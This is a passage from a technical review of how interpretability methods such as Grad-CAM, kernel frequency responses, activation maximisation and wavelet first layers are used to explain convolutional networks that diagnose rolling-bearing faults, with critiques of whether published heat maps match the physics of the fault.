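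Enlarging the map hides this, because interpolation turns a 37 by 37 grid into smooth shapes that look as detailed as the spectrogram underneath. Tang and colleagues warn that interpolated maps can look convincing without being faithful. Liefstingh and colleagues also average maps over many recordings, which removes even more of the timing because the impacts occur at different moments in each recording. Any stripes therefore blur together, while the horizontal bands reinforce one another.

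Multilayer Grad-CAM can't restore the spacing between impacts either, because the spectrogram lost it before it reached the network. The spectrogram needs finer time resolution. Windows of 64 samples with a step of 32 would give a column every 2.7 milliseconds, or about three and a half for each gap between impacts, but would space the rows 187.5 Hz apart. Half a second would then fill 186 columns. The network would also have to preserve that resolution, since a single pooling step that halved the number of columns would leave 93 for 54 impacts, again fewer than two each.

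## What do the network's filters respond to?

A heat map explains the network's output for one recording at a time. The filters are fixed once training ends, so an analyst can also examine them directly to find which signals they respond to. The result describes the network as a whole. If the network takes a raw signal, the analyst can express the result in hertz and compare it with the bearing's fault frequencies and the machine's resonances.

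### The frequency response of a kernel

The list of weights in a one-dimensional filter is its kernel. Sliding a kernel along a signal is what signal engineers call finite impulse response filtering, and their standard description of such a filter applies here without change. For a kernel with K weights w[0] to w[K−1], and a signal with f_s samples per second, the frequency response is

W(f) = Σₙ w[n] · e^(−j2πfn/f_s)

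where j is the square root of −1. A steady tone with frequency f and amplitude A comes out as a tone with the same frequency and amplitude A·|W(f)|. A plot of |W(f)| therefore shows which frequencies the kernel passes and which it suppresses.

A kernel of 64 weights, applied to a signal sampled at 12,000 samples per second, can be matched to a 3,000 Hz tone by repeating the weights 1, 0, −1, 0 sixteen times. Its response peaks at 3,000 Hz and falls to zero 187.5 Hz to either side, a distance equal to the sampling rate divided by the number of weights. A kernel of this length can't cleanly separate tones closer together than that. An outer-ring fault in the CWRU bearing produces lines only 107 Hz apart, and at 3,107 Hz the response is still 54 per cent of its peak. The kernel can select the region around a resonance, but it passes neighbouring lines in that region together.

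The same limit appears in the time domain. The kernel covers 5.3 milliseconds of signal, but the impacts are 9.3 milliseconds (112 samples) apart. The kernel overlaps at most one impact at any position, so no single output value can depend on the spacing between impacts.

A longer kernel alone would not solve this. Separating the outer-ring frequency of 107 Hz from the inner-ring frequency of 162 Hz takes about 220 weights. But the raw signal usually has little energy at either frequency, and a linear filter can only strengthen or weaken frequencies already in the signal.

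A first layer has many kernels, which makes its responses hard to read one by one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *TFN*, average them over the C kernels of the layer:

H(f) = (1/C) Σᵢ |Wᵢ(f)|

Chen, Wang and colleagues trained networks on CWRU recordings whose energy lies mostly in four frequency bands. In networks with ordinary first layers, the kernels' average frequency response, H(f), rose at only one of the four. They conclude that these layers extract too little information. The average doesn't quite support that conclusion, because the next layer multiplies each feature map by its own weights. It can amplify a weak response, suppress a strong one, or subtract one from another. H(f) shows which frequencies pass easily through the first layer, but the network may use only some of them.

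### How deeper layers can register the fault frequency

The 107 Hz rhythm becomes accessible after the first nonlinear step. ReLU removes the negative half of every cycle of the 3,000 Hz tone that swells and fades 107 times a second. The average of what remains over a cycle is the tone's amplitude divided by π, so it rises and falls with the amplitude and adds a 107 Hz line to the spectrum. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window, has a similar effect. *Study on the Interpretability of One-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two and found that max-pooling recovers the envelope well if the window is at least one cycle long, whereas ReLU recovers it only partly.

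Pooling also lets later kernels cover more time. If the output of the 64-weight kernel is pooled in windows of 16 samples, the next layer receives 750 values a second. A kernel of 16 weights in that layer depends on 319 samples of the original signal, or 27 milliseconds, which contain two or three outer-ring impacts. This kernel can separate frequencies 47 Hz apart, so it can respond differently to 107 and 162 Hz if training gives it suitable weights.

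Wang and colleagues looked for this behaviour in trained networks. They compare a stack of convolution and pooling layers to the zoom Fourier transform, which shifts a narrow band of frequencies down to zero, filters out the rest and keeps fewer samples, so that a short transform can examine the band in detail. To make the layers readable, they built very bare networks with one kernel per layer and no ReLU, and trained them to tell a healthy bearing from one with an outer-ring pit. Every kernel had 20 weights. The first pooling step reduced the number of values by a factor of 20 and each later one by a factor of 2. These settings give the following limits:

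| Layer | Values per second | Time the kernel spans | Smallest gap between frequencies it separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,600 | 0.8 ms | 1,280 Hz |
| 2 | 1,280 | 16 ms | 64 Hz |
| 3 | 640 | 31 ms | 32 Hz |
| 4 | 320 | 63 ms | 16 Hz |

The spans for layers 2 to 4 count only the kernel's own inputs, which earlier layers have already blended over a slightly longer stretch.

On Wang and colleagues' own test rig, the shaft turned 20 times a second and the calculated fault frequency was 61.03 Hz. For the damaged bearing, the output of the second layer of a four-layer network had peaks at 59 Hz and its multiples, up to the seventh. On CWRU recordings of the smallest outer-ring pit, where the calculated fault frequency was 107.36 Hz, another four-layer network gave peaks at about 108 Hz and its multiples. Both networks classified every test signal correctly. Wang and colleagues report that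 Borghesani, Herwig and colleagues had already found the fault frequency with a single-kernel layer in 2023, but not as many of its multiples.

The CWRU match is the more convincing of the two. On the other rig, three times the shaft rate is 60 Hz, which is closer to the observed 59 Hz than the calculated fault frequency is. The input lasted 0.78 seconds, too short to resolve differences much below 1.3 Hz. On the CWRU bearing, the nearest multiples of the shaft rate are 90 and 120 Hz, too far from the observed frequency to be confused with it.

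Even there, the peaks are weak evidence of what the network learnt. A second-layer kernel in the first experiment can only separate frequencies at least 64 Hz apart, so it can't have isolated a 59 Hz line from its neighbours, and all seven lines passed through it. The first pooling step had already extracted the lines by taking an envelope, which it would do to some extent even with untrained weights. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network.

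They also varied the depth. Accuracy was 93.86 per cent with six layers and reached 100 per cent with five or four. They attribute the lower accuracy to too much pooling, which pushes the frequency range below the fault frequency, and advise stopping when the range covers one to three times that frequency. The five-layer network doesn't fit this explanation well. Its last pooling step leaves a range of 0 to 40 Hz, yet it also reached 100 per cent, if less steadily. Pooling can fold a 61 Hz component down to 19 Hz, so the rhythm may still have been present at a false frequency. The network may equally have used amplitude, which differed clearly between healthy and damaged signals in the deeper layers and could have been enough to separate only two classes.

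### Activation maximisation

Deeper filters have no frequency response of the simple kind, because nonlinear steps come before them. Activation maximisation gets round this by searching for the input that makes a chosen neuron respond most strongly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used it to draw pictures of object classes in the same paper that introduced saliency maps. The network's weights stay fixed, and a program looks for the signal x that maximises

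J(x) = a(x) − λ Σₙ xₙ²

Here a(x) is the output of the neuron, or the score of a class, and λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the program could often raise a(x) without limit by making the signal louder. It starts from faint random noise, obtains the gradient by backpropagation and repeats the step

xₙ ← xₙ + η · (∂a/∂xₙ − 2λxₙ)

until J stops rising. The step size η is small.

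For a neuron in the first layer, algebra gives the signal that excites it most, so no search is needed. Before the ReLU, and leaving out any constant, the neuron's output is a(x) = Σₙ wₙxₙ. The bracket in the update is zero when xₙ = wₙ/(2λ), so the signal is a scaled copy of the neuron's kernel. At this level, the method therefore gives no information beyond the frequency response. If the program instead maximises the energy of the whole feature map for a signal of fixed energy, the best signal is a steady tone at the frequency where |W(f)| peaks, apart from effects at the ends.

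Jia, Lei and colleagues (2018) applied activation maximisation to bearing classifiers in *Deep normalized convolutional neural network for imbalanced fault classification of machinery*. Their main aim was to handle data in which some faults are much rarer than others. They tested their network on three bearing data sets with single and compound faults, and found that the kernels act as filters and become more complex in deeper layers.

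The first half of that finding is true of any convolution kernel by definition, and the second follows partly from the network's architecture. A deep neuron depends on a longer stretch of signal and combines several earlier filters, so its preferred input would tend to look more complicated even before training. For diagnosis, the complexity of the preferred signals matters less than their content, such as the frequency at which they ring and whether their bursts repeat at the fault frequency.

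In *Interpretability of deep convolutional neural networks on rolling bearing fault diagnosis*, Yang, Li and Zhang (2022) combined activation maximisation, which produces the signal the network responds to most strongly, with saliency maps of individual recordings. On two data sets, they saw distinct features for the different health conditions, and they report that these features agree with established diagnostic knowledge.

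This is evidence of plausibility. The two methods use the same derivatives, so they don't count as independent evidence. If the search started from a real recording instead of noise, its first step would add the gradient that a saliency map displays, minus a small fraction of the recording. Both methods can therefore give misleading results in input regions where the score has levelled off.

If the search for the outer-ring class produced bursts 112 samples apart, that would be a good sign, because random noise has no such rhythm and the program would have had to build it from the network's gradients. But the bursts would not show how much the network uses the rhythm on real recordings. The search finds one signal that is sufficient for a high score, and there may be many others. A different random start or a different λ can lead to another one, and the signal it finds need not resemble anything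 a bearing produces. A useful follow-up would be to feed the network a plain 3,000 Hz tone, because if the tone scored nearly as high, the bursts would not be necessary for a high score.

### Restricting the first layer

Because ordinary kernels are hard to interpret, some researchers restrict the first layer to kernels of a known shape. Training then adjusts a few parameters of the shape instead of every weight.

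SincNet, which Ravanelli and Bengio designed in 2018 to recognise speakers from their voices, uses band-pass filters. Each kernel is the difference between two low-pass filters:

w[n] = [sin(2πf₂n) − sin(2πf₁n)] / (πn)

The two learnt parameters, f₁ and f₂, are the band's edges in cycles per sample. The range of the index n is symmetric about zero, and the weight at n = 0 is 2(f₂ − f₁). Tapering the filter towards its ends reduces leakage from other frequencies. *Interpretable CNN models for computationally efficient bearing fault diagnosis* (2025) applies learnable sinc and Gaussian filters to bearings, and lists filter size among the design choices that strongly affect performance.

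Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *WaveletKernelNet*, chose wavelets, which are short oscillations that die away. One of their kernels is the Morlet wavelet, a tone under a bell-shaped curve:

ψ(t) = (C/√s) · exp(−(t − u)²/(2s²)) · cos(5(t − u)/s)

C is a constant. Increasing the scale s stretches the wavelet and so lowers its frequency, while u shifts it in time. Training adjusts both, but because the layer slides every kernel along the whole signal, changing u mostly delays the feature map. The physical interpretation of a Morlet kernel therefore depends almost entirely on s.

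They tested three wavelets on a tapered roller bearing at 1,200 revolutions per minute, with six kinds of damage and a healthy state. Each figure is an average over 20 runs:

| First layer | Mean accuracy on the bearing data |
|---|---|
| Laplace wavelet | 99.91% |
| Morlet wavelet | 92.85% |
| Mexican hat wavelet | 92.61% |
| Ordinary kernels | 89.59% |
| Sine function | 86.72% |

The Laplace wavelet starts abruptly and then fades, like the ringing after an impact. Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that it did well because of this similarity, and that the sine layer did poorly because a sine suits steady vibration. The wavelet also came first on data from helical gears and an aircraft engine's bevel gears.

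The comparison shows that the shape of the first layer affects accuracy, but it gives less evidence of what the network learnt. The kernels had 16 weights at 96,000 samples per second, so each covered a sixth of a millisecond, about half a cycle of a 3,000 Hz resonance. That is long enough to register the onset of a burst and little more. The whole input lasted 10.4 milliseconds, a fifth of a shaft revolution. An outer-ring pit gives fewer impacts per revolution than half the number of rollers, so even a bearing with 20 rollers would produce only about two impacts per input. The network therefore reached 99.91 per cent accuracy with almost no opportunity to measure a fault frequency.

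Li, Zhao and colleagues also plotted the first layer's output for one signal. The Laplace layer's output showed the impacts most clearly. The ordinary layer's output was also concentrated at the impacts, while those of the Morlet and Mexican hat layers were spread out. A physically meaningful shape is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a kernel to respond to impacts.

The readable first layer also reveals little about the layers above it. For 100 kernels, using wavelets reduces the first layer from 1,700 parameters to 200, but the rest of the network has 45,101 unrestricted parameters.

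### Filters that compute an envelope

The networks in *TFN* go a step further and use pairs of kernels. The two kernels in a pair have the same frequency but differ by a quarter of a cycle, as cosine and sine do. The layer outputs

h = √(h_real² + h_imag²)

where h_real and h_imag are the results of the two convolutions. For a kernel tuned to a resonance, h is approximately the envelope of the signal in that band. The layer therefore performs the first two steps of envelope analysis, filtering and taking the envelope, and leaves the spectrum to the later layers.

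A designer could also fix that last step in advance. One pair of kernels with a learnt centre frequency and bandwidth could feed a fixed Fourier transform, and a final linear layer could weight 100 lines of the envelope spectrum for each of three classes. The network would have about 300 learnt parameters, and an engineer could read off the weight on 107 Hz for the outer-ring class. The design would make the network resemble envelope analysis. Training would decide only which band to filter and which lines to weight, so an engineer would need to check those choices.

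Chen, Wang and colleagues kept an ordinary convolutional network after their layer. They tried three kernel shapes: tones whose amplitude follows a fixed bell curve, Morlet wavelets, and chirplets, which are short tones whose frequency can rise or fall. On CWRU recordings with ten classes, all three did better overall than SincNet and WaveletKernelNet, and accuracy was close to 100 per cent with 64 or more kernels. SincNet did much better than a network with ordinary kernels, although the sine layer had done worse than ordinary kernels in the earlier wavelet tests. Such rankings depend on the data and the details of each layer.

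They then trained networks with only eight kernels in the first layer and compared the average response with the four frequency bands where the CWRU recordings have most of their energy. The chirplet layer peaked in all four bands and nowhere else, while the layer of fixed-width tones also peaked at two frequencies outside them. The Morlet layer hardly changed during training and had only one faint peak. Yet networks with Morlet layers had been about as accurate as the others in the main comparison, so a well-tuned first layer doesn't seem necessary for high accuracy.

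Later work uses similar evidence. *CTNet* (2025) gives each chirplet kernel four learnt parameters, for bandwidth, time shift, frequency and rate of frequency change. It was more accurate than the models it was compared with on public, laboratory and industrial bearing data, and analysis showed that its kernels' frequency bands were concentrated where the raw vibration has prominent signs of the fault. *Interpretable Mechanical Fault Diagnosis Method Based on Dual-Tree Complex Wavelet Transform* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a layer of complex Morlet wavelets and reports average accuracy of 99 per cent on the CWRU and Paderborn data and 98 per cent on locomotive bearings. It plots the kernels' combined bands before and after training and shows that the kernels moved towards the bands characteristic of the fault. This comparison is valuable because it separates the effect of training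 from the initial design.

### Fault feature or machine resonance?

In all these studies the kernels act on the raw vibration, where the bands with the most energy are usually resonances. How strongly this setting favours resonances can be seen from the Morlet formula. A wavelet of scale s has a centre frequency of 5/(2πs), and nearly all of it lies within 3s on either side of its centre. At 12,000 samples per second, a wavelet tuned to 3,000 Hz spans about 19 samples and fits easily in a kernel of 64 weights. One tuned to 107 Hz spans about 530 samples, so the same kernel can hold only an eighth of it.

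The Laplace wavelet raises the same doubt for a different reason. It has the same form as the simple model of the impulse response h(t), so a network that fits the wavelet's frequency to its training data is fitting the ringing of the machine that produced the data.

*FedMamba-ChebKAN* (2026), a paper on training fault detectors across several sites, removed one 250 Hz band at a time from CWRU signals and recorded the effect on a trained model. The model relied on the bands at 3.25 to 3.75 kHz and 4.0 to 4.5 kHz to classify ball, inner-ring and outer-ring faults, and also on 0.5 to 0.75 kHz for outer-ring faults. Removing any other band lowered the probability of the correct class by at most 0.06. The paper identifies the bands the model relied on as resonance regions that engineers commonly use for envelope analysis of this data set.

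All three faults share two of the bands, so a kernel centred on 3.5 kHz is not an "outer-ring detector", even if its response closely matches the band. The model must use something else to tell the faults apart, perhaps the relative strength of the bands or the timing of the bursts inside them. If it uses timing, the kernel acts as the band-pass filter an engineer would apply before computing an envelope spectrum, and the diagnostic feature is in the later layers. If it uses relative strength, it may depend on the test rig. The first layer's frequency response is the same in both cases, so it can't show which cue the model uses.

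Tang and colleagues note that in networks with built-in signal processing, a change in speed, sensor mounting or the path from defect to sensor can move the relevant components out of the learnt bands. They advise testing the physical match under such changes rather than inferring it from visualisations made with one laboratory data set. They also describe a wavelet network whose filters lined up with the bearing's fault frequencies. Filters applied to raw vibration would need very long kernels to do this, and the result would be strong only if the filters also followed the fault frequencies when the shaft speed changed.

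One network in the same review computes its filter weights from the shaft speed using fitted polynomials. It scored an average of over 97 per cent on gearbox and bearing data recorded at varying speeds. The centre frequencies of its filters can change in proportion to shaft speed, as fault frequencies do, or stay fixed, as resonances do. Plotting them against shaft speed would show which pattern the trained filters follow.

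## Do published heat maps match the physics of the fault?

Published heat maps usually match the physics of the fault. Most of the class-activation studies in the 2026 review by Tang and colleagues report that the highlighted regions agree with the calculated fault frequencies or with the bursts in the signal. Such a match is stronger evidence in some studies than in others, depending on the form of the input, how the researchers chose which maps to publish, and whether a network that had learnt nothing would have produced the same map.

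### Peaks in the envelope spectrum

The clearest matches come from networks that receive an envelope spectrum, where each fault frequency has a known position. In *An interpretable deep learning method for bearing fault diagnosis*, Lu, Bray and colleagues (2023) used Paderborn recordings of two bearings with real outer-ring damage, two with real inner-ring damage and two healthy ones, each at three operating settings. They computed an envelope spectrum for each piece of 6,400 samples, or a tenth of a second. They then divided the frequencies by the shaft rate to convert them to orders, where order 1 means once per shaft turn, so the outer-ring fault frequency lies at order 3.05 whether the shaft runs at 900 or 1,500 rpm. Their network has three convolutional layers, takes orders 0 to 30 as its input and classified 98.4 per cent of the test pieces correctly.

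The main idea is a library of past cases that holds a Grad-CAM map for every training piece. When the network classifies a new piece, a program retrieves the training pieces of the same class with the most similar maps, so that an engineer can compare the new spectrum with known cases. One version, CAM-Full, compares the maps over all 30 orders, and the other, CAM-Sub, compares them only in bands around the fault frequency and its next two multiples.

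Lu and colleagues show one test piece for each fault. The outer-ring piece has high peaks at orders 3.05, 6.10 and 9.15, where an outer-ring fault should produce them, and both versions retrieved cases with similar maps. In the inner-ring piece, Grad-CAM gave high weight to the region around order 4.9, the inner-ring fault frequency. This is a good match, and because it is expressed in orders, it holds at any shaft speed.

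The retrieved inner-ring cases match the physics less well. The four training pieces that CAM-Full ranked as most similar had very low weight around order 4.9, although they belong to the same class. CAM-Sub did retrieve cases with high weight there, but this was almost certain because it compares maps only in the fault bands. Either the network recognises some inner-ring damage without relying much on the main fault frequency, or Grad-CAM fails to show that it does.

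Grad-CAM can also show three bright peaks for this network when the decision used only one of them. After the last convolutional block, a global max-pooling step keeps only the largest value of each feature map. Suppose a feature map has the values 5, 4 and 3 at the first three multiples of the fault frequency. Only the 5 reaches the classifier, so setting the 4 to zero would leave the score unchanged, unless another feature map peaks at the same place. But Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by a single weight, so it still draws the second peak four-fifths as bright as the first.

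Global max-pooling also discards the position of the largest value. The classifier's input therefore doesn't include whether a peak lay at order 3.05 or 4.9, and the classifier can distinguish the two only by the shape of the peak or the spacing of its neighbours. Shifting a whole spectrum along the axis and classifying it again would show how well it distinguishes them.

Lu and colleagues also tested the maps without relying on visual inspection. They ranked the training pieces by how closely their maps resembled those of test pieces with the same label, removed the closest ones and trained ten new networks on the rest. Removing 40 per cent of the training pieces at random left accuracy at 98.9 per cent. Removing the same number by rank lowered it to 93.4 per cent with CAM-Full and 92.8 per cent with CAM-Sub. The drop was largest for inner-ring faults, where the networks recognised an average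 of 157 of 192 test pieces after CAM-Full removal, compared with 188 after random removal.

The maps therefore contain information about which training examples matter. Ranking the examples by the fault bands alone worked about as well as ranking them by the whole map, which mildly supports the bands' importance. But removing the training examples most similar to the test examples would probably lower accuracy under any sensible measure of similarity, and Lu and colleagues didn't try the simplest one, the distance between the spectra themselves.

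Brito, Susto and colleagues (2022), in *Fault Diagnosis using eXplainable AI*, make a match between heat map and physics easier to interpret by controlling the training data. They record the machine in its current state and add synthetic fault vibration based on what engineers know of each fault. They train a one-dimensional network on the spectra of these mixtures, then use it to classify real faults. They tested this on three data sets, for rotors, bearings and gears, and report that the network learnt characteristics that experts use and applied them to the real signals. Because the researchers chose the features that distinguish the training classes, they can check Grad-CAM's heat maps against those features, at least on the synthetic signals. If a network trained this way also classifies real faults correctly, that is better evidence than the heat map that it uses those features.

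### Bursts in the raw signal

On a raw signal, a heat map that matches the physics should show a row of bright stripes, one for each impact. The maps in *Multilayer Grad-CAM*, described earlier, agree with the physics in both time and frequency, which is better than agreement in only one. Tang and colleagues describe two later papers with similar results. Su, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the bright regions matched the fault period calculated from the bearing's geometry and the shaft speed. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a network whose first layers perform known signal-processing steps, and found that its Grad-CAM maps coincided with the periodic impacts.

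Correct spacing between stripes is weaker evidence than it seems that the network uses that spacing, which is the quantity an engineer would measure. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so it gives nearly identical outputs for the nearly identical bursts from a pit in the outer ring. If the filters respond to one burst, they respond to all of them, and the stripes in the map are 9.3 milliseconds apart because the bursts in the CWRU signal are. The map would look the same whether the network used the spacing or only the shape of a single burst.

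Even the response to the bursts may need no training. Take a filter whose weights wₙ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². Its output a at any position, before the ReLU, has the mean square

E[a²] = σ² · Σₙ xₙ²

where the sum covers the samples under the filter. The output is therefore usually large wherever the signal is loud. If a burst has ten times the amplitude of the background, typical values in the feature map are ten times larger there. Further layers of convolution and ReLU preserve this ratio if they add no constants, because multiplying their input by ten multiplies their output by ten. Grad-CAM adds up feature maps of this kind, so a map with one stripe per impact may only retrace the loud parts of the signal.

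A trained network can learn to ignore loud parts of a signal that don't help it. To check whether it has, a researcher needs recordings in which the fault isn't the loudest part, such as a bearing signal with knocks from a neighbouring machine. If the map highlights the weaker fault bursts and not the knocks, loudness can't explain the highlighting.

A further problem with Su, Chen and colleagues' maps is that they don't depend on the class score. They were made with Eigen-CAM, which extracts the dominant pattern from the feature maps by singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a table of numbers into its main components. The map for a recording would therefore be the same whether the researcher asked about an inner-ring fault, an outer-ring fault or a healthy bearing. It shows what the convolutional layers respond to most, which may differ from what decided the class.

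### Bands in the spectrogram

In *Explainable bearing fault diagnosis based on class activation mapping*, Jeon, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on spectrograms of recordings from the Society for Machinery Failure Prevention Technology (MFPT). They applied class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, and report "strong alignment" between the maps and the inner- and outer-race fault frequencies (BPFI and BPFO). They conclude that the network learnt diagnostically meaningful patterns.

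A match of this kind needs checking against the frequencies where the energy of the impacts lies. In an ordinary spectrogram these are the resonance bands, so a map that highlights the impacts should be bright in the kilohertz range. A bright band at about 100 Hz would mean that the network uses frequencies where the fault has left little energy and which are close to multiples of the shaft rate.

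The band would also have to be very narrow. In the Grad-CAM map of Liefstingh and colleagues' simple network, the CWRU bearing's BPFO lies in the bottom cell and its BPFI on that cell's upper edge. A map this coarse could not match BPFO for one fault and BPFI for the other.

A spectrogram can also show the fault frequency through the spacing of stripes or lines. Windows much shorter than the gap between impacts give vertical stripes one fault period apart. Windows long enough to span several impacts give fine lines inside the resonance band, spaced by the fault frequency. A paper that claims a match has to show that its heat map is fine enough to resolve this spacing. A spectrogram of the envelope would put the fault frequency itself on the axis, so a bright band at BPFO would correspond directly to the fault frequency.

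Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Neural Network with Attention Mechanism and Visual Vibration Signal Analysis*, make a more modest claim, about the energy in frequency bands. They recorded bearings with laser-made damage of four sizes at six loads and four shaft speeds, from 10 to 35 turns a second. They computed a spectrogram of each eight-second input using windows of 2,048 samples and shrank it to 28 by 28 pixels, so each pixel covers 229 Hz and 0.29 seconds. Even at the lowest speed, the shaft turns almost three times in that interval, so the image shows how much energy each broad band holds but not how often the impacts occur.

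The network has two convolutional layers and an attention module, whose extra weights strengthen some feature maps and positions and weaken others. It misclassified 10 of 5,184 validation inputs (99.81 per cent accuracy), while the same network without the module misclassified 42. Its twelve classes combine three fault positions with four shaft rates, with no healthy class. The network therefore had to recognise the shaft rate as well as the fault, and some of what a heat map highlights may only help identify the shaft rate.

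Zhang and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with the spectrograms by eye. For inner-ring and ball faults, the maps covered weaker bands that contain fault information. For outer-ring faults, which gave the strongest vibration, they covered nearly all frequency bands. The highlighted area also grew as the shaft turned faster. Zhang and colleagues attribute the first finding to the radial load, which acts directly on the outer-ring fault, and the second to faster rotation, which puts more energy into the impacts. The physics is correct, but it explains why the vibration is stronger, and a map that followed only vibration strength would widen in the same way. A map that covers nearly every band also doesn't pick out any feature of the fault.

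In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a heat map did not simply follow loudness. On a recording of a ball fault, the plain network's map was bright almost only in the loud low-frequency bands, while the attention network's map also covered quieter high-frequency bands. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attention module shifts the emphasis from the signal's amplitude to its distribution over frequency. The module may instead even out the feature maps, which would make the heat map more even whether or not the classifier uses the quiet bands. Masking those bands in the input would help to separate the two explanations.

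On another recording, the plain network's map was brightest in an empty zone between two bands of signal. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had relied on the wrong features and would probably do worse on new data. They tested neither network on new data, and the plain one was right more than 99 per cent of the time. The map could equally have been wrong. If researchers blame every mismatch on the network rather than on Grad-CAM, they can't use the comparison with physics to detect a misleading heat map.

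### Maps at changing speed

Changing the shaft speed makes it harder for a heat map to match the physics by accident, because fault frequencies follow the speed while resonances stay roughly where they are. In *Fusion of Quadratic Time–Frequency Analysis and Convolutional Neural Networks*, Al-Sa'd, Jalonen and colleagues (2024) used recordings from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology in which the motor speed varies continually. They cut the recordings into tenth-of-a-second pieces and turned each piece into a quadratic time–frequency picture. Such a picture is sharper than a spectrogram in time and frequency at once, but it contains false patterns that a further filter has to suppress. A network with five convolutional layers classified the pictures as healthy, inner-ring fault, outer-ring fault or ball fault with 99.99 per cent accuracy.

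For each class, Al-Sa'd and colleagues joined the Grad-CAM maps of the first 80 pieces into an eight-second strip and compared it with the shaft speed. They found a "moderate correspondence" between speed and the frequencies that the bright region covers. The network's accuracy is almost perfect, but they say that its attention needs improvement. They give no correlation coefficient, though their interpretation is more cautious than that of most papers.

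The way the maps were processed limits what the strips could have shown. Al-Sa'd and colleagues applied a one-second moving average, which multiplies a variation at frequency f, in hertz, by |sin(πf)/(πf)|. Their analysis of the motor speed found variations at 8 and 9.15 Hz. The average removes the first completely and leaves less than 2 per cent of the second, so any correspondence must come from slower changes in speed. Resolution is also a limit, because four pooling steps before the last convolutional layer reduce 128 rows to at most 8. If the map comes from that layer, as is usual, each row covers about 1,250 Hz, while a change of speed typically moves a fault frequency by tens of hertz.

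A bright region that grows and shrinks with speed may again reflect loudness, since faster impacts are stronger. The healthy bearing could serve as a check because it has no fault frequency. If its map followed the speed as closely as the others did, a fault couldn't explain the match. Al-Sa'd and colleagues print a strip for the healthy class but don't measure how closely any of the four strips follows the speed.

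They learnt more from the network's errors. When the noise was as strong as the signal, 69 to 100 per cent of each class's errors occurred below 1,200 rpm, in the lowest third of the speed range. The researchers suggest that the impacts are weaker at low speed and disappear in the noise. This analysis covers all 35 minutes of data per class and compares the errors with how often each speed occurred. The result is consistent with a network that depends on the strength of the fault vibration, though it can't show which property of the vibration the network uses.

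### Choosing and judging the maps

A few printed maps can support a general claim only if they are typical. The three studies with the fullest accounts differ in how they chose them:

| Study | Inputs with a printed map | How the researchers chose them | How they judged the match | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 2 of 576 test pieces, plus retrieved cases | One "representative" piece per fault | By eye | Retraining after ranked or random removal |
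| Zhang and colleagues | About 15, from a set with 5,184 validation inputs | By hand, mostly with the largest damage | By eye | Same network without attention |
| Al-Sa'd and colleagues | 320 of 84,000 pieces | First eight seconds of each class | By eye, against shaft speed | None for the maps |

Only Al-Sa'd and colleagues chose their examples by a fixed rule, and they reported the weakest match. That may be a coincidence, as their task was also the hardest. Hand-picked examples can't be used to estimate how often maps match. Even random selection wouldn't help much with so few examples. If half of all maps matched, two maps picked at random would both match a quarter of the time.

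None of the three studies shows a heat map for a wrong class, although making one takes almost no extra work. For example, a researcher can give the network an outer-ring recording and compute the Grad-CAM map for the inner-ring score. Suppose only one feature map contributes, and it responds to bursts, with a weight of 0.5 for the outer-ring class and 0.3 for the inner-ring class. After the usual scaling to full brightness, the two heat maps are identical. The outer-ring map then correctly shows that bursts raise the outer-ring score, but it doesn't explain why the network chose that class over the other. The studies also don't show a map from an untrained network, which would reveal how much of the pattern comes from the signal and the architecture alone.

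A heat map that matches the physics of the fault can still obscure other evidence that the network used. Yang and colleagues, who applied Score-CAM to gearboxes, point out that a standard network may base its decision on a mixture of significant and insignificant features. Colour scales and thresholds make the faint parts of a map easy to overlook, even though many faint regions can together outweigh one bright peak.

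Some researchers have begun to assess interpretability with numbers instead of by eye. *Multilayer Grad-CAM* defines three indicators of how explainable a network is, and Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed the method in *CNN-Based Rolling Bearing Fault Diagnosis Method With Quantifiable Interpretability* to make interpretability measurable. Tang and colleagues suggest scoring a heat map by the share of its total that falls within known fault-frequency bands.

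Such a score needs a fair baseline. For the outer-ring fault on Lu and colleagues' scale, bands of 5 per cent on either side of orders 3.05, 6.10 and 9.15 cover 1.83 of the 30 orders, so a completely even map would score about 6 per cent. That baseline is too low, because a map that merely copied the envelope spectrum would score 40 per cent if 40 per cent of the spectrum's total height lay in those bands. A score of 45 per cent would then be weak evidence about the network, but it would be impressive if the bands held only 10 per cent of the spectrum's height. Averaging the difference between the map's score and the spectrum's over all test recordings, including those the network misclassified, would also remove the problem of hand-picked examples.

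### Location and cause

In a review that searched three databases up to June 2026, Tang and colleagues describe many of these matches as confirming that networks learn the physics of the fault. Their overall conclusion is more cautious: maps from class activation methods are "localization evidence rather than proof of causal fault reasoning", especially for weak early faults and in safety-critical maintenance. One reason is that adding noise or rescaling the signal can move the highlighted region without changing the predicted class. They also state that agreement with physics doesn't by itself establish that a map is faithful to the network.

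Judging a heat map against the physics of the fault means asking both whether the highlighted region caused the network's output and whether the component behind that region caused the machine's fault. Tang and colleagues give the example of a gearbox defect that also causes vibration in the shaft and at neighbouring bearings. A heat map may mark all of these responses, and the network may use them, but the map doesn't show which part needs replacing.

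## Is a heat map true to the network it explains?

A heat map can match the physics of a fault and still misrepresent how the network reached its diagnosis. Sometimes the attribution method's arithmetic causes the error, which for Grad-CAM can be shown with a feature map of just two cells.

### How Grad-CAM can go blank

Suppose a feature map has two cells, one at 3 kHz and one at 1 kHz, and a recording gives both an activation of 1. The gradient of the outer-ring score is +2 at 3 kHz and −2 at 1 kHz. Grad-CAM averages these gradients before multiplying by the activations, so the feature map's weight is zero and the heat map is blank. The score still depends on both cells. If it is linear in them, zeroing the 3 kHz activation lowers the score by 2, and zeroing the 1 kHz activation raises it by 2.

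Such cancellation is a particular risk when position along an axis represents frequency. For example, a network that receives an envelope spectrum may have a filter that responds to any narrow peak. To tell inner-ring and outer-ring faults apart in the CWRU data, the network should raise its outer-ring score for a peak at 107 Hz and lower it for a peak at 162 Hz. Training would therefore tend to give the two positions opposite weights, and Grad-CAM would average away the evidence that separates the faults.

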